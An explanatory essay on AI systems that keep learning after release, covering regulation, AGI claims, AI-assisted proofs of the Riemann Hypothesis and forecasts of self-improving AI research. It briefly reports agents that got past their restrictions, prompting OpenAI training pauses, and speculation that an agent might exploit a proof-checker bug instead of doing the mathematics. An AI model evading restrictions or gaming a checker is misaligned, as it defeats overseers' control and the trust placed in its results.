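The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already covers systems that adapt after release. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices. The provider must assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must also limit the risk that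 the system later learns from biased outputs, and design it so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The legal assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's category for legal work covers courts rather than private firms.

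In 2022, the US Congress authorised a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration that describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that finds fractures might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds 95% of the fractures in a sealed test set. The manufacturer would need a new application to extend the software to children's X-rays, unless the plan covered that change.

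Both sets of rules allow changes that someone can describe in advance. That works for a fracture detector, but a general assistant that learns on the job is valuable because nobody has to list beforehand what it will learn. A developer could still set limits on the assistant's behaviour, such as a minimum refusal rate, and test whether it stays within them.

An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, argues that regulators also rely too much on a model's size or training compute, because a small model could gain dangerous abilities in use while staying below every threshold. It proposes dividing liability as the law does for electricity. The developer would have to build safeguards that keep working as the model learns, and whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm after that. The deploying firm chooses what the model learns from, but a small firm has little means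 of detecting the kind of drift that Shao's agents showed during routine work.

### Is safety what holds these models back?

The column in Mint also says that safety concerns are "probably" all that keeps laboratories from releasing models that keep learning, but it cites no laboratory in support. The evidence for this claim is indirect. The experiments above show that the danger is real, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 showed that a major laboratory will delay its models over safety. But those pauses followed incidents in which agents got past their restrictions, so they do not show why companies keep released models frozen. Tablan and colleagues list a new round of safety testing among the costs that make updates prohibitive for many organisations, but their company sells the alternative.

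The technical explanation has more direct support. Models trained with published methods still forget what they learned earlier, become less able to learn new things, or need more data than one user provides, and few researchers have tried these methods on the largest models. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also notes that serving separate weights for each user would be expensive. These obstacles would remain even if nobody worried about safety. Still, published research can't rule out that a laboratory has solved them and is holding the result back.

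The two explanations also overlap, because forgetting how to refuse harmful requests is both a technical fault and a safety problem. Cursor Tab, the programming tool that does keep updating its weights, largely avoids both problems because its users share one model with one narrow task and can ignore a bad suggestion.

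## How soon could such a system exist?

Two prominent executives say that general AI already exists. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the September 2026 release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

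### Has AGI already arrived?

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some are practical, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The Society concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra does well on several of the proposed indicators, and nobody has directly tested it on others.

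The best evidence for the claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. The agent has to explore each one, work out the goal and plan its actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than the median person.

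The harness accounts for the 37-point gap between those scores, so an agent evidently does much better on this test if it can remember what it worked out a few moves earlier. The score provides little evidence about whether the agent would still remember it a week later, after the context has been cleared. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize itself warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

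Astra's other results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are hard to compare with definitions of AGI that use people as the standard, because a score of 41% could be poor or excellent depending on what a skilled adult would get.

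Whether Astra counts as AGI depends largely on whether learning has to last. It long ago passed the oldest standard still in use. Musser recounts that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay because language models could already do things that nobody had trained them to do. Learning within the context might be enough for Morris and colleagues, but Burnell and colleagues also compare a system's memory with that of ordinary adults. In the second month of a new job, an adult can remember what they learned in the first without rereading a transcript. A frozen model can match that only if its notes count as part of the system and work well enough.

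Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### Evidence of rapid progress

METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, and METR finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would mean an eightfold increase every year.

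If that trend continued, models would soon handle projects that take a person months. But the tasks in these tests have a fixed starting point and a result that someone can score, while in a month of office work the goal can change partway through and much of the work depends on earlier conversations with colleagues. A model that succeeds half the time is also less useful than it sounds if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded.

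The evidence from mathematics is more striking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the six months that began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known geometry problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. On 8 September the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In October OpenAI published more than 700 results at once. On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. That day Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

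Forecasters had not expected such a result so soon. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis by 2050, and some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

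### What the Riemann proof settles

The zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ the standard estimate of that number. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if Riemann was right, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards,

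$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For a million, the formula allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,627, so the actual error is 129. Computers can check any finite number of such cases, but only a proof covers all of them.

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines in Lean, the proof-checking language, and a four-page note. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, issued a joint statement certifying the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces it in full. It lists four conditions, all of which the proof met:

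1. The hypothesis in Mathlib says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that hypothesis and not an easier one with the same name. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. Each step follows from the ones before. Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

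Sutherland (2026) recorded in the public log of one of these checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two of his checks were still running on the evening of 20 November.

It was reasonable to worry about a bug in the proof checkers. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen an agent try this unasked, but he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof. An error would now have to get past several independent programs, including this one, so the classical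 Riemann Hypothesis is about as well checked as any theorem with such a long proof could be.

News reports seem to disagree about this, mostly because they describe different days or different standards. On 20 November, AFP correctly reported that nobody had independently verified the claim (Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026)). Two days later, the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. The institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). In December, it had still not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*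 (2026)).

Reports also differ on how much Alpöge proved. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. His code also contains a proof of the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, and this passed Sutherland's checks too. It does not cover the wider conjectures about other L-functions. A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, runs to 900 pages. Alpöge's announcement led to its release before it was finished, and mathematicians are still working through it.

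The Navier–Stokes result is less settled. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put its whole argument into Lean, and in November mathematicians told AFP that it appeared correct but still needed full vetting.

### What the mathematics says about AGI

By August, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, although it improved an older result on the way. Anthropic reports that the model then offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Only three months later, Claude and Alpöge had the full proof. OpenAI had proved a weaker statement in October, that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more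 shocking" (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026)).

What each partner contributed is less clear. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own expertise. He says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This comes close to T4 on the CLE Team's scale, where a person sets the problem and the agent does the research. James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one group has since cut it to about 76,000 lines, so people may understand it sooner than its original length suggested.

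The proof makes it hard to maintain that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. At first glance, Keating thought its methods were completely different from those of the October result, which had combined many familiar ideas. But mathematics is the field where a system can best learn and work without teachers, because a proof checker catches every mistake. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check whether a seating plan will keep guests from quarrelling.

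The results also come from several systems. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra only to formalise and verify the argument. The Riemann proof came from an internal version of Claude. As the AGI Society observes, when abilities are spread across several AI systems, no one system has them all, so these proofs can't settle whether Astra is AGI.

### A succession of frozen models

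A company could keep its AI up to date and improving even if no single model learns after release. It would collect the current model's mistakes, train a successor on the corrections, test and release it, then repeat the process. If AI systems did most of this work, the series of models would come to resemble a machine that teaches itself.

Suppose a customs office changes a form in March. The current model files the old version, the office rejects it, and the harness saves a note. If enough firms share their rejections, the model released in July can complete the new form without a note. Updating through new releases avoids two of the problems with models that change in use, because every user shares the same weights and evaluators can test a fixed file before anyone relies on it. But the update comes four months after the form changed, and a firm that keeps its records private contributes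 nothing to later models. If only one firm knows an official's preferences, they would probably never appear in the training data.

In its amended share prospectus, Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude already helps to build the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports the details. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. From July to September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates safety audits. Since April, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, not counting shares.

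These figures come from a company that was selling shares, and they measure activity better than progress. Lines of code are a particularly weak measure of progress. For example, the first version of the Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as the later one.

Even a real 45-fold gain in programming would speed up research much less than 45 times, because research includes other work. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

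$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI speeds up programming by a factor of $s = 45$ and programming takes up half of the time, research goes about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, research goes about eight times as fast, and the remaining 10% takes up more than 80% of the new total time. In AI research, that remainder could include waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips or deciding which results to believe.

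### Would the loop sustain itself?

A feedback loop can speed up, keep a steady pace or run down. Suppose each new model makes researchers, human and artificial together, $p$ times as productive, while the next improvement takes $d$ times as much research as the last. The time between models then changes by a factor of $d/p$. If the first step takes a year, the later ones could go like this:

| Step | $p=3$, $d=2$ | $p=2$, $d=2$ | $p=2$, $d=3$ |
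|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 12 months | 41 months |

In the first column, the steps keep getting shorter, so any number of further steps would fit into three years. Real steps could not keep shrinking this way, because every model needs a training run and factories take years to add chips. But even a few quick steps could greatly change a forecast.

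Nobody knows which column describes AI research. The prospectus gives evidence that $p$ is above 1. There is also evidence that $d$ is above 1 in related fields, such as chip design, which now needs far more researchers to sustain its old rate of progress. According to Understanding AI, nobody can be sure, but the skill behind the Riemann proof may resemble what is needed to improve AI models, in which case progress could accelerate within months.

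The prospectus also gives some evidence that the loop can't yet run without people. Anthropic's engineers direct and review what Claude writes. The company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which would be surprising if the model could replace its staff. But part of this growth was in sales and other departments, and revenue rose much faster than headcount, to 86 times its level in the last quarter of 2024.

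Safety pauses can also slow the loop, and OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Pauses matter most to the succession of frozen models, which depends on one training run after another. A pause at one company delays its next model by roughly the length of the pause, but it delays the whole field only if rivals pause too. OpenAI's pauses had no obvious effect on the mathematical results of October and November, though some of those results may have come from models trained earlier.

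In September Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the release of frontier models without stopping it. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the idea "worth considering". Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. If companies act on such warnings, forecasts based on past growth will turn out too early, even if the pace they predicted was technically possible.

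### The case for later

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast later that year. They argue that workers are useful largely because of what they learn on the job, so a model that starts each day without that experience can't replace them, however clever it is. By June 2026 Patel seemed more hopeful, judging by the title of his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

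Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that several abilities are still missing. A system would have to collect its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it is facing, and learn new information without losing the old. Present methods depend on people to prepare the data. Liu thought Google's Nested Learning probably only made a model "forget a little bit less". He added that when several parts of a model learn at once, it becomes hard to tell which of them caused a mistake.

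Others think the gap matters less or will close by itself. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that larger systems will appear to learn the way people do, without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. He may well be right, but that wouldn't make them the self-taught system in question. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guesses that solving the problem will take three to five more big papers.

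Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun doubt that language models are the right place to start. Sutton wants agents to learn from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. LeCun has long argued that human-level intelligence needs a model of the physical world, and that predicting words does not provide one. The mathematical results weaken any claim that these models cannot produce new ideas, but they have little bearing on the arguments about bodies, objects and lifelong learning.

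### Did 2026 solve continual learning?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", which can now be checked. Amodei had already said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked.

With a few weeks of the year left, the public evidence is against Douglas. In April Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning among the things AI lacked. In October the best system in the Continual Learning Exam had frozen weights. The published methods for updating weights still have serious drawbacks.

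Douglas could reply that agents with good notes now learn enough on the job to be useful, and the gains that Mirtaheri and colleagues got from transcripts alone would support him. He also didn't define "satisfying", and a laboratory might have a solution it hasn't published. His prediction is probably wrong so far, or partly right if notes count. Tao's forecast about the Riemann Hypothesis was more than two decades too late, while Douglas's about continual learning seems to have been too early, so recent surprises aren't all reasons to expect earlier dates.

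### What the forecasters are forecasting

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg says it is premature to declare that AGI exists. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, a forecast he repeated in September 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. It would cover everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

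Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI during 2026. At Davos in January he said it was five to ten years away. About the end of May he told an audience at Stanford that it might come in 2030, "plus or minus a year". Marcus (2026) compares these two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and sides with the earlier one. By October Hassabis's estimate was two to three years, and he said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

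| Who, and when in 2026 | Forecast | What counts as AGI | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Brockman, September | Already here | No definition given | Brockman called it his personal view |
| Legg, September | By 2028 | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance |
| Legg's full AGI | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI | The whole range of human cognition | No probability given |
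| Hassabis, January | 2031 to 2036 | Every human cognitive ability, including an Einstein's or a Mozart's, and physical skill | No probability given |
| Hassabis, May | 2029 to 2031 | Not restated | "Maybe" |
| Hassabis, October | 2028 or 2029 | Human-level AI, in Tom's Guide's words | No probability given |
| Marcus, about June | Not this decade | The same as Hassabis in January | Stated as certain |

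Different definitions of AGI explain a large part of the spread. Legg's 2028 date is for minimal AGI, while Hassabis's original range of 2031 to 2036 is for a standard similar to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. That is within Hassabis's range, so the two may have agreed almost completely.

Differences in definition don't easily explain why Hassabis changed his mind. If he still means the same thing by AGI as he did in January, the latest date in his forecast has moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. Tom's Guide attributes the change partly to progress with agents that carry out long tasks. Hassabis has also admitted that he used some urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. He may also have lowered his standard without saying so.

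Marcus accepts the January definition but disagrees about how close AI is to meeting it. The dispute is about evidence, so a better definition would not resolve it. Some of the evidence has changed since he wrote. Hassabis said in January that solving any number of Erdős problems would fall far short of true invention. The Riemann proof is a harder case, though mathematicians don't yet know how inventive it is. It also doesn't demonstrate ability in the arts or physical skills, which both men require.

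None of these forecasts is directly about a system that keeps learning after release. Hassabis's comes closest, because he says AI needs continual learning before it becomes AGI. His date of 2028 or 2029 therefore implies that researchers will solve continual learning by then. Legg's minimal AGI might need less, since a frozen model with a good notebook could perhaps do what most people typically do in a day, even if not what they do in a year.

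Legg has also proposed a way to decide when his forecast has come true. The system must first pass tests of all the usual human cognitive tasks. Teams with full access to its inner workings then spend months searching for weaknesses. If they find none, it qualifies. A company that finished such a system in December 2028 might not know it until the middle of 2029. If the system kept learning during those months, the teams would also have to decide which version had passed.
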